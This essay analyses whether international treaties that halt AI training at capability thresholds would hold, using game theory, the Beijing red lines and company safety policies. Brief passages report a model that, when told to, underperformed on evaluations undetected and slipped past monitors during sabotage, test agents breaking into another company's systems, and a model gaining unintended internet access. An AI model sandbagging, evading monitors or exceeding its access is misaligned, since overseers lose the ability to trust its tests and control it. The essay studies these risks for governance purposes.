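# Whether AI halt agreements would hold when their capability triggers fire

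## Halts triggered by AI capability and the objection that they fail when due

A capability-triggered halt is an agreement between states to stop specified kinds of AI training once AI systems show a named dangerous capability or reach a set level on a proxy measure for it. The capability or proxy is the trigger. The level at which the parties set it is the threshold, which could be a test score or an amount of compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). The agreement doesn't restrict development until the threshold is reached, and nobody knows at signing when that will happen.

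An immediate moratorium, unlike a conditional halt, would begin without waiting for a dangerous capability to appear. The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty that pauses AI training worldwide, because it believes no country or company will hold back for long while others carry on. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposed preventing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people across most cognitive work, through an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large-scale training and restrict research. Governments would give up products and research as soon as a moratorium began, whereas under a conditional halt they would give up little until the trigger fired.

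### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a conditional treaty in *Time* in November 2024. He built on "if-then commitments", promises that take effect if particular dangerous capabilities appear, which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other AI scientists had recommended in *Science* that year. Barten was concerned about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and its developers cannot correct or stop it. Under his treaty, the signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to a loss of control.

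Barten made the halt conditional because many people find a global pause unacceptable while artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most cognitive work) may still be a long way off. But one technical breakthrough could shorten the wait to a few months of training, so the rules have to exist beforehand. The Observatory added in the South China Morning Post in 2025 that a treaty would solve a coordination problem, since the United States and China may each hesitate to regulate alone for fear of giving the other an advantage.

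*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turned the idea into provisions. A compute threshold, for which the paper gives no figure, determines which models need monitoring. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. Once a model passes it, an institute or another public body tests the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. The institutes must be convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. If they find that it does, the signatory states must ensure that its development stops. The rule would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and unlike several rival plans, it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

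Passing the compute threshold therefore triggers only an inspection, and the inspectors' verdict triggers the halt. The two versions of the treaty differ in what stops after that. The version in Time would halt all potentially unsafe training in the signatory countries, while Scholefield and colleagues would pause only the model that failed. Under the narrower rule, the leading state would have to stop first, and a rival just behind it could keep training up to the same point. Other AI work would continue. Barten exempted systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling, and general systems whose developers could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year.

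The provisions depend heavily on the institutes. Scholefield and her co-authors concede that the science of testing is immature. A change in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score, and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. An institute may therefore be unable to determine whether a model is acceptable, and the provisions do not settle whether training continues in the meantime. Each institute may also get deep access only to models built in its own country, and the others would then have to accept its findings. American and Chinese bodies would each rule on their own country's models, watched by the governments that would lose most from a halt. China had no official institute when the paper appeared, though five Chinese institutions did similar work, and the South China Morning Post article noted that the existing international network left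 China out.

### Decisive advantage, defection and breakout

Critics of such treaties see a decisive strategic advantage as the reward for cheating. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead, in technology and in other respects, that is "sufficient to enable complete world domination", as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). Bostrom wrote largely about AI systems, but *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) notes that he counted governments among the competing agents, so the term fits a state too. For a state, it means a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

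That is a high bar, and it rises as rivals improve. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may need to be safe from existing and future attacks. A first-mover advantage is a broader concept that covers whatever a state gains by reaching a capability before its rivals, decisive or not. A state might think a lesser advantage worth cheating for, but the objection is strongest when the prize is domination.

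Defection means continuing or resuming development that the agreement forbids, openly or in secret. A breakout is a form of defection in which a party moves quickly from compliance to a forbidden capability, aiming to succeed before others can respond. The breakout time is how long the defector needs to get from the permitted level to the advantage it seeks. Rivals have time to notice a breakout and react if the agreement stops everyone two years short of that advantage, but hardly any if it stops them a few weeks short.

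### The objection in premises

Set out step by step, the objection to capability-triggered halts runs as follows:

1. The trigger fires only when AI systems have, or are close to having, very powerful capabilities.
2. States expect capabilities of that kind to give a decisive strategic advantage to whoever has them first.
3. The gain from defecting is therefore greatest when the halt falls due.
4. Every party can see that its rivals face the same gain, so the fear that one of them will defect is greatest then too.
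5. The agreement is therefore most likely to break at the moment for which the parties wrote it.

Barten's treaty fits the opening premise by design. Its trigger fires late because its supporters don't want to restrict ordinary development. This delay makes the treaty easier to sign, but it could also make the halt hard to maintain once it is triggered.

The claim about what states expect is harder to establish. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys expert statements and finds one camp, which it calls the dominance doctrine, that fully shares this expectation. People in this camp expect AI systems to take over most of the work of AI research. Progress would then depend on how good a state's existing AI is at that research, so the leader would improve fastest and a small lead would keep growing. The leader could use the same systems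 to develop military technology until it could disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. Holders of the replacement doctrine would reject this premise, because they expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power. Holders of the extinction doctrine accept that AI will become that powerful but doubt that any state will control it. These are the views of researchers, company heads and commentators, and governments may not share them.

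Even if governments do hold this belief, the gain from defecting peaks at the trigger only if the triggering capability is close to one that gives a military advantage. A capability might alarm inspectors without helping any army win, or it might need years of further work before a military could use it. In either case, a state that defected when the halt fell due would be taking a risk for a distant and uncertain return.

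### Aschenbrenner's version and Amir's

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much-quoted version of the objection in his essay series Situational Awareness (2024), as part of a longer argument that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. He called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that governments that understood AI well enough to take the safety risk seriously would also understand that economic and military predominance was at stake, and that a state a few months behind might never catch up. If the race were close, he argued, any arms control around the arrival of superintelligence would be "extremely unstable" because breakout is "too easy". He meant that there is too much incentive to race through an intelligence explosion (a burst of progress in which AI systems improve AI) and too much fear that others will do so.

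In a footnote, Aschenbrenner compares this instability to that of nuclear disarmament. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a crash programme by either side could not have overturned the balance. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much more fragile, because a country that broke the treaty could quickly threaten to overpower everyone else. He thinks AI would be similarly fragile if a lead of mere months were decisive. He also limits the argument to a tight race. If an American-led coalition were clearly going to win, he expects China would accept a deal offering non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for non-proliferation.

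In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026), Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher in international relations at Deakin University, directs the objection at conditional pauses. He dismisses a permanent freeze on all AI as a cartoon that few serious people support, and instead criticises a narrower plan in which frontier development slows at agreed risk thresholds and the few actors able to build such systems verify the slowdown among themselves. He argues that states associate AI with survival, influence and military advantage, and that each would have to slow down today without being able to confirm that its rivals had done the same. Such a freeze, he argues, fails as soon as one party suspects another of defecting. He thinks nuclear arms control is still a good model for drawing red lines and keeping crisis channels open, but a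 poor one for enforcement, because inspectors can visit a centrifuge plant, while the data, algorithms, compute and talent behind AI are scattered across the world economy.

Amir's main example does not support so strong a conclusion. After the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced 7-nanometre chips for Huawei within a year. But China had not agreed to those controls, and how a state responds to a rival's restrictions is a poor guide to how it would behave under a limit that binds both. Amir also disagrees with Scholefield and colleagues about compute, which they favour as a measure partly because it is a physical, countable resource with a concentrated supply chain. If they are right, the parties could monitor chips and data centres even where nobody can inspect the model itself.

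### Gain and fear

Aschenbrenner mentions the incentive and the fear together, but they are separate motives and a drafter would treat them differently. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post of August 2026, sets out game theorists' labels for a state's payoffs in the four possible outcomes: R when both sides comply, T when the state defects and its rival complies, S when the state complies and its rival defects, and P when both defect. The gain from defecting is T − R, what the state wins by cheating a rival that complies. The fear corresponds to P − S, what the state saves by having defected too when its rival defects.

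If both differences are positive and both sides still prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If only the fear is positive, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself, and breaks the agreement only because it mistrusts the other.

Inspections, chip tracking and open channels between governments reduce fear because they show a state what its rivals are doing. They do much less to reduce the desire for gain. A state that wants superiority for its own sake will still want it after inspectors confirm that everyone else is complying, and may want it more, since it would then be the only one ahead. Detection deters such a state only if the others can respond within the breakout time. Otherwise, the drafters have to make the advantage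 smaller or more distant, or attach a penalty that takes effect before the breakout succeeds.

Writers differ on which motive dominates. Amir writes almost entirely about fear of dependency, surprise and inferiority. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that states act to protect their survival and not to expand, which excludes much of the motive of gain, and they conclude that states will race only if they believe others will. Barten has had to face both motives. In *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*, a podcast episode of May 2025, the host raised the problem of parties that have strong commercial or military reasons to break the rules when cheating may be hard to detect. The treaty paper leaves part of this problem aside. A defector would hope to obtain a superintelligence that does what its owners intend, and the Existential Risk Observatory's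 own summary lists the geopolitical risks of such a system as out of scope so far.

The main reply to the objection is that a state which loses control of its AI suffers along with its rivals, so a successful breakout could ruin the state that carried it out. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the survival of the state that built it.

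### What a judge of such an agreement has to settle

Researchers who want to prevent a race have themselves listed parts of this dispute as open. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what a decisive strategic advantage would look like, how capable an AI it requires, and whether cyber attacks or mass persuasion would be enough to secure it. It also raises the possibility that a state could win a large economic lead with AI workers no more capable than human ones, and convert that lead into lasting control without pushing capabilities any higher. Someone who has to accept, reject or draft a capability-triggered halt needs answers to a wider set of questions:

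- Does the trigger name a capability that states want, or only one that inspectors fear?
- How much would a state gain by defecting at that point, and how soon would its rivals find out?
- Do American and Chinese leaders expect the first state past the threshold to dominate the other?
- Would the AI that exists when the trigger fires deliver such an advantage against a nuclear-armed opponent?
- How likely, and how bad, must loss of control be before it outweighs the gain?
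- Do the governments concerned believe that they share this danger?
- What have states done in the past when a moratorium stood between them and a strategic opportunity?
- Could the parties set the threshold early enough that the prize is still out of reach when the halt begins, and would they sign if they did?

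## Comparing proposed triggers with the capabilities states want

How much a state would gain by breaking a halt depends partly on which capability triggers the halt. An intelligence service would have obvious uses for an AI system that can break into well-defended computers. Governments would have less obvious uses for a system that copies itself onto other people's servers against its owner's wishes. If drafters could limit the triggers to capabilities that governments fear and do not want, the objection might seem much weaker.

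### The Beijing red lines and later lists

In March 2024, Chinese and Western experts agreed on a list of dangers that could serve as triggers, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines:

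- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** AI systems must not be capable of copying or improving themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to unduly increase its power and influence.
- **Assisting weapon development:** no system should make anyone much better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
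- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines.

The signatories wanted governments to register large training runs and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the lines. The proposals did not include a halt. They also left the measurements for later, and the signatories urged researchers to devise them before crossing the lines became a real risk.

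The line on power seeking forbids conduct, while most of the others forbid an ability, so inspectors could find it crossed only after a system had misbehaved, in use or in a test. The line on self-improvement has an ambiguous qualifier about human approval. On a loose reading, a government could have AI do its AI research as long as officials approved each step, so the line would permit the activity that states are most likely to want. On a strict reading, a system able to do the research unaided has crossed the line even if officials approve, which would give states a reason to defect.

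Proposals from 2025 and 2026 set triggers in different ways. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty names no single capability and lets the AI safety institutes decide whether the trigger has been met. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which she thinks could work without trust between the two governments.

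Companies have had to be more exact, because they apply thresholds to their own models. Anthropic's current safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and for automated research. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has a top level for cyber capability, called Critical. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, made replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, but in October 2024 the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing.

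The table shows what a government could do with each capability on the Beijing list, including these later refinements. The last column is an inference from those uses, and no government has endorsed it.

| Trigger | What it measures | What a state could do with it | Want, fear or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research or self-improvement | Whether AI can replace a leading research team or sharply speed up AI progress | Extend a lead in AI, then in weapons, robotics and energy | Both: a strong want, with fear of a rival's success and of losing control |
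| Offensive cyber capability | Whether AI can find unknown flaws and attack well-defended systems unaided | Spy, sabotage, prepare for war, and repair its own systems | Both: a strong want, with fear of attack and of accidents |
| Help for expert teams with novel chemical or biological weapons | Whether AI can stand in for scarce specialists | Run a secret weapons programme, or prepare defences | Mostly fear; some want, chiefly where specialists are lacking |
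| Help for amateurs with known chemical or biological weapons | Whether people with basic training could cause mass casualties | Very little, since a state can employ experts | Fear |
| Autonomous replication | Whether AI can copy itself and keep running without approval | Little without control; with control, run cyber operations that spread by themselves | Fear, with some want for a controllable form |
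| Strategic deception | Whether AI can mislead its developers and testers | Hide a model's abilities from foreign inspectors | Mostly fear; a want for a state that plans to cheat |
| Power seeking | Whether AI acts to increase its own influence | Nothing it could rely on | Fear |

### Automated research and cyber attack

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes close to describing what great powers compete for. It covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly upset the global balance of power. The company's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, the company tests only for automated AI research, which is easier to assess and could quickly lead to automated research in the other fields.

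A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. It also meets the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, fitting two years of normal progress into one, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, a normal year brings a ninefold gain (3 × 3), and a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

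Anthropic concedes that this second test "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026 it defined the threshold as a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and it revised the definition in April and July. The July version excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays constant or falls. Rival governments would have more reason than one company's staff to dispute such a definition. If inspectors waited until they could observe the doubled pace, the leading state would have gained some of the benefit before the halt began.

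Cyber capability is easier to test. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. An intelligence agency would want either ability for espionage, and an army could use it to disable an opponent's networks. Even a government with no plans to attack would want it to find flaws in its own systems in time to repair them.

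Governments also have reason to fear this capability, in their own systems as well as their rivals'. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported a warning from American and Chinese security experts about an AI system that launched a military cyber operation or interfered with a nuclear command network. Washington or Beijing might then have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. This risk gives both states an interest in controlling how such systems operate, but much less reason to go without them while the other might have them.

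### Weapons, replication and deception

Help for amateurs is the trigger that overlaps least with military demand. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers AI that could help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. A state can already recruit trained chemists and biologists, so giving millions of other people the same ability would mainly increase the number of enemies who can hurt it.

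This is less certain for help given to experts. Anthropic's higher threshold covers a model that a well-funded team could use in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, to design and deploy a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. Earlier, in 2025, the company added a threshold that referred directly to "moderately resourced state programs". A government without those specialists would gain more from such a model than the United States or China, which have large scientific establishments. So middle powers may want this capability more than the two states whose signatures a halt most needs.

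The same Beijing red line covers replication and self-improvement, although governments would probably value the two very differently. Copying adds nothing to a state's research, and an escaped system can't be relied on to serve its owner's purposes. The main exception is a tool that spreads through an opponent's network and still obeys instructions. A trigger limited to unapproved copying would not cover that tool, but a trigger on any ability to copy would cover part of the cyber capability that states want.

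Deception is harder to classify, because it could help a state cheat. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, reports tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that it hid secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and judged it less likely overall to break safety restrictions than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model was told to evade monitoring, these results are poor evidence that it would deceive anyone unprompted. But a defecting government could give the same instruction before foreign inspectors arrived, and the capability that most worries inspectors would then help the state keep a dangerous model's test results below the trigger.

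The capabilities proposed as triggers differ in their military usefulness, largely as expected. Automated research and cyber attack have obvious military uses, amateur weapon-making and uncontrolled replication have few, and expert weapons work and deception fall somewhere in between.

The contrast between feared and wanted capabilities is of limited help to a drafter because developers build most of them into one general-purpose model. If a halt is triggered because a model has become too helpful to would-be poisoners, the next model, which the halt forbids, would probably be better at that, but also at programming, research and breaking into computers. A state that stopped would give up all of these. Its temptation to defect therefore depends on what further training would bring as well as on what the inspectors measured. A trigger based on a shared fear may be easier to agree on, but it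 makes the halt easier to keep only if it fires well before the wanted capabilities arrive, or if the parties can remove the danger without stopping development.

When a trigger concerns help to amateurs, states could often manage the danger without halting training. Anthropic responds to that threshold by filtering dangerous requests, controlling access and testing its safeguards for ways around them, while training continues. Similar restrictions on the public would do little about a state's cyber attacks or automated research, because the state itself would be the user.

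Some of the military uses that governments want most appear on none of these lists. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) mentions intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, and routine administration. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. Armies could keep using existing models for this work during a halt on frontier training. That might make the halt more acceptable, but it would not satisfy a government that expected the next model to do the work much better.

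### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's pauses

Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

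Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that meet or approach its threshold for automated research. If it has a significant lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. It makes no firm promise for a close race against a careless competitor, the situation critics of a capability-triggered halt have in mind. Since April the policy has allowed for a pause in such a race too, and in the current version the company says it "would strongly consider" one.

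Anthropic's older pledge was weaker than many people had supposed. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let the company lower its protections if competitors did not meet similar standards. On their account, Anthropic used to begin with strong commitments that it could relax, and now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse, but on balance they would rather the company be candid than make a promise that nobody would keep.

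OpenAI paused some of its training after an accident in July 2026, when agents it was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some of its research and then, on 7 August, concluded that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical in cyber capability. It had rated earlier models no higher than High, the level below. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. The pause covered the company's latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported for Time that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

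OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the use it monitored, and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In case it had seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs web pages' code. Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In trials with experts, it also broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a protected operating system.

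OpenAI released Astra two days later, having judged its safeguards sufficient. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level but allowed its release once the company judged them sufficient.

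Later in September, a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Meanwhile, OpenAI had cancelled the October launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), including tests of honesty. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

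### Firms as evidence about states

OpenAI's record fits the contrast between capabilities that an owner wants and those it only fears. It released a model with exceptional cyber skills but withheld GPT-6.1, which it told Bloomberg fell short in keeping to its authorised scope and in describing its work to users. Those faults would also have annoyed customers, so holding the model back did not require much sacrifice. Still, OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer will accept some delay and expense in a competitive market. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, noted that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth at the time of the August pause, and that its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion in the second quarter.

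Still, OpenAI chose these short interruptions itself and could end them whenever it was satisfied. A halt between states might last for years, and other governments would influence when work resumed. OpenAI could also limit the public's access to Astra's cyber skills and still earn money from the rest of the model, whereas a government that halted training would get no benefit from the model it didn't build.

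Anthropic's change of policy gives the critics more support, because competition led the company to withdraw a promise to stop. But Anthropic said it acted out of fear of what less careful rivals would do, and it still promises to match competitors' precautions when it has strong evidence of them. A state with those preferences would be in a stag hunt, and good inspections could give it the assurance it lacks. There is some reason to doubt the stated motive, because a company can more easily admit that it fears careless rivals than that it wants market share. Even if the motive is sincere, it is weak evidence of whether a government would give up military superiority once it had that assurance.

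Firms also answer to governments, which can stop a leading developer in their jurisdiction. Muhammad Amir's article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The company could comply only by disabling them for every user, and it said rival systems could already reproduce the weakness officials had flagged. In that case, though, the United States was not giving up an advantage to China under a treaty, and no authority can compel the two countries as the Commerce Department can compel Anthropic.

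The companies' experience is a better guide to how parties might treat the trigger itself. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a high threshold, which would bring costly protections or even a pause. A national institute testing its own country's models would face similar pressure, and if the threshold were as disputable as the one for automated research, the institute could easily conclude that a model had not reached it.

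Rivals would also have trouble judging a declared pause. Liu quotes online commentators who wondered whether laboratories would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failed run. A foreign government judging a rival's announcement would be an outsider too, and would have more to lose by believing it.

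## Working out what a state gains by defecting

A government bound by a halt can compare the payoffs it expects from keeping the agreement and from breaking it. The comparison uses the same four payoffs that distinguish defecting for gain from defecting out of fear: T for cheating while the rival complies, R when both comply, P when both cheat, and S for complying while the rival cheats. The simplest calculation treats the AI as an ordinary weapon and leaves out any danger that it escapes control.

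*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a nuclear arms race as an example. Building a weapon costs 1, and a state that is armed when its rival isn't can take 2 from the rival. A state that builds alone therefore gains 1, and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1, and if neither builds, both stay at 0. Building leaves a state better off by 1 whatever its rival does, although both states do worse when both build than when neither does.

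### How repetition can sustain restraint

If the two states chose only once, both would build. But parties to a halt choose repeatedly, so each can make its restraint depend on what the other did before. The harshest such policy is to comply until the other side cheats and then never comply again. Game theorists call this a grim trigger, which is unrelated to the capability triggers in halt agreements.

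Whether this threat works depends on how much a state cares about the future. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one, from 0 if only today counts to nearly 1 if tomorrow counts almost as much. Permanent restraint is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when

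δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose R is 3 and P is 1. If T is 5, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5, so even a fairly impatient state would comply. If T is 50, δ must be at least 47/49, or about 0.96. A state with a δ of 0.9 would value permanent restraint at 30 in both cases. It would value cheating at 14 when T is 5, but at 59 when T is 50.

How quickly rivals retaliate also matters, because a round lasts as long as a defector can cheat before they do. If T is 5, a government that values each year at 96 per cent of the one before would comply even if cheating went unanswered for almost 17 years. If T is 50, it would comply only if its rivals would notice and respond within about a year.

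The calculation also works only if there is no known last round. If both states knew which round was the last, both would cheat in it because nobody could punish them afterward. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### When victory removes the punishment

Restraint can still be possible when the temptation to defect is very large. With T at 500, the required δ is 0.996, and some degree of patience is enough for any finite T. A decisive strategic advantage is worse than a large T because it removes the threat that sustains restraint. The formula assumes that the defector gets only P in every later round, but a state that can impose its will on all rivals can avoid their punishment.

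Let W be what the winner receives in each round after victory. If victory is immediate, cheating is worth W/(1 − δ) and restraint is worth R/(1 − δ), so cheating pays whenever W is larger than R, whatever the value of δ. Patience no longer helps sustain restraint, and a far-sighted government has more to gain from a permanent advantage than a short-sighted one.

Such a government might still hold back if it doubted it would succeed. Suppose its bid succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves it with P permanently. Cheating is then worth qW + (1 − q)P per round. With W at 50, R at 3 and P at 1, cheating is the better choice once the chance of success exceeds 2/49, or about 4 per cent.

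A promise made beforehand is a poor substitute for the lost threat of punishment. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), finds it hard to imagine a commitment that would bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage, since the normal pressures of international politics would no longer apply. He raises the possibility of building the promise into the AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to create a successor without that safeguard. The United States might be reluctant to accept such a strict constraint.

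Delaney also points out that crushing a rival could still hurt the winner. The winner would lose trade and divert resources from its own growth, and its cities would be at some risk if part of the rival's nuclear arsenal survived. These harms reduce W, but in the example, a state certain of success would still cheat unless they brought W down from 50 to 3.

For the prospective loser, S may also be permanent. *Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence on the nuclear model breaks down when the winner's monopoly could last almost forever and would be fatal to the loser. Each side then has a reason to launch an unfinished system to stop the other from deploying one first. This holds even if the advantage isn't real, as long as both governments believe it is.

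### The RAND model of a race to AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, presents a more detailed model. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them then builds AGI and receives A, while the other receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below one half.

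If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents shared dangers such as misuse, uncontrolled AI and conflict between great powers. It doesn't include spending on chips and electricity. Setting c to zero leaves out catastrophe, and a country then always gains by accelerating, because this improves its odds without causing any loss.

The gain from better odds, g, is the improvement in the chance of being first multiplied by the difference between first and second place, or (0.5 − x)(A − B). Under Abraham and colleagues' condition, a state races when g exceeds c. The table applies their formulas to the invented values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, which make g equal to 20.

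| What the country and its rival do | Payoff to the country | If c = 15 | If c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 65 | 55 |
| Both keep to baseline (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 45 | 35 |
| Its rival accelerates alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 25 | 15 |

When c is 15, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each ends up with 45 when mutual restraint would have given it 60. When c is 25, a country facing a cautious rival gets 55 by accelerating and 60 by showing restraint. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. It has the structure of a stag hunt, so mutual restraint is now stable, but mutual racing is still stable too.

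Raising the cost c reduces the desire for gain but not fear. The gain from cheating a compliant rival (T − R) is g − c, which falls from 5 to −5 as c rises from 15 to 25. The gain from accelerating when the rival does (P − S) is g, or 20 in both cases, because a country bears c anyway once its rival accelerates. With c at 25, a country should therefore keep to the baseline only if it is at least 80 per cent confident (20/25) that its rival will too. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues want ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

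They also let the game run over time, since countries can revise their plans as AI develops. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress. Each gets C if both keep to the baseline and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets F. The game ends when AGI arrives, so nobody can punish the winner afterwards. If the countries fix their pace at the outset, mutual restraint is stable when

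((1 − p)/p) × (g − c) < C − F.

The left side is the net gain from accelerating alone, multiplied by the probability that AGI arrives in the current round. The right side is the interim returns a country loses by accelerating alone. If accelerating alone instead raises interim returns, the right side is negative, and restraint is stable only if c exceeds g by enough to offset that gain.

Restraint is easier to sustain if both countries follow a grim trigger. After rearrangement, the condition becomes

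(p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) + c > (1 − p)g + p(F − D).

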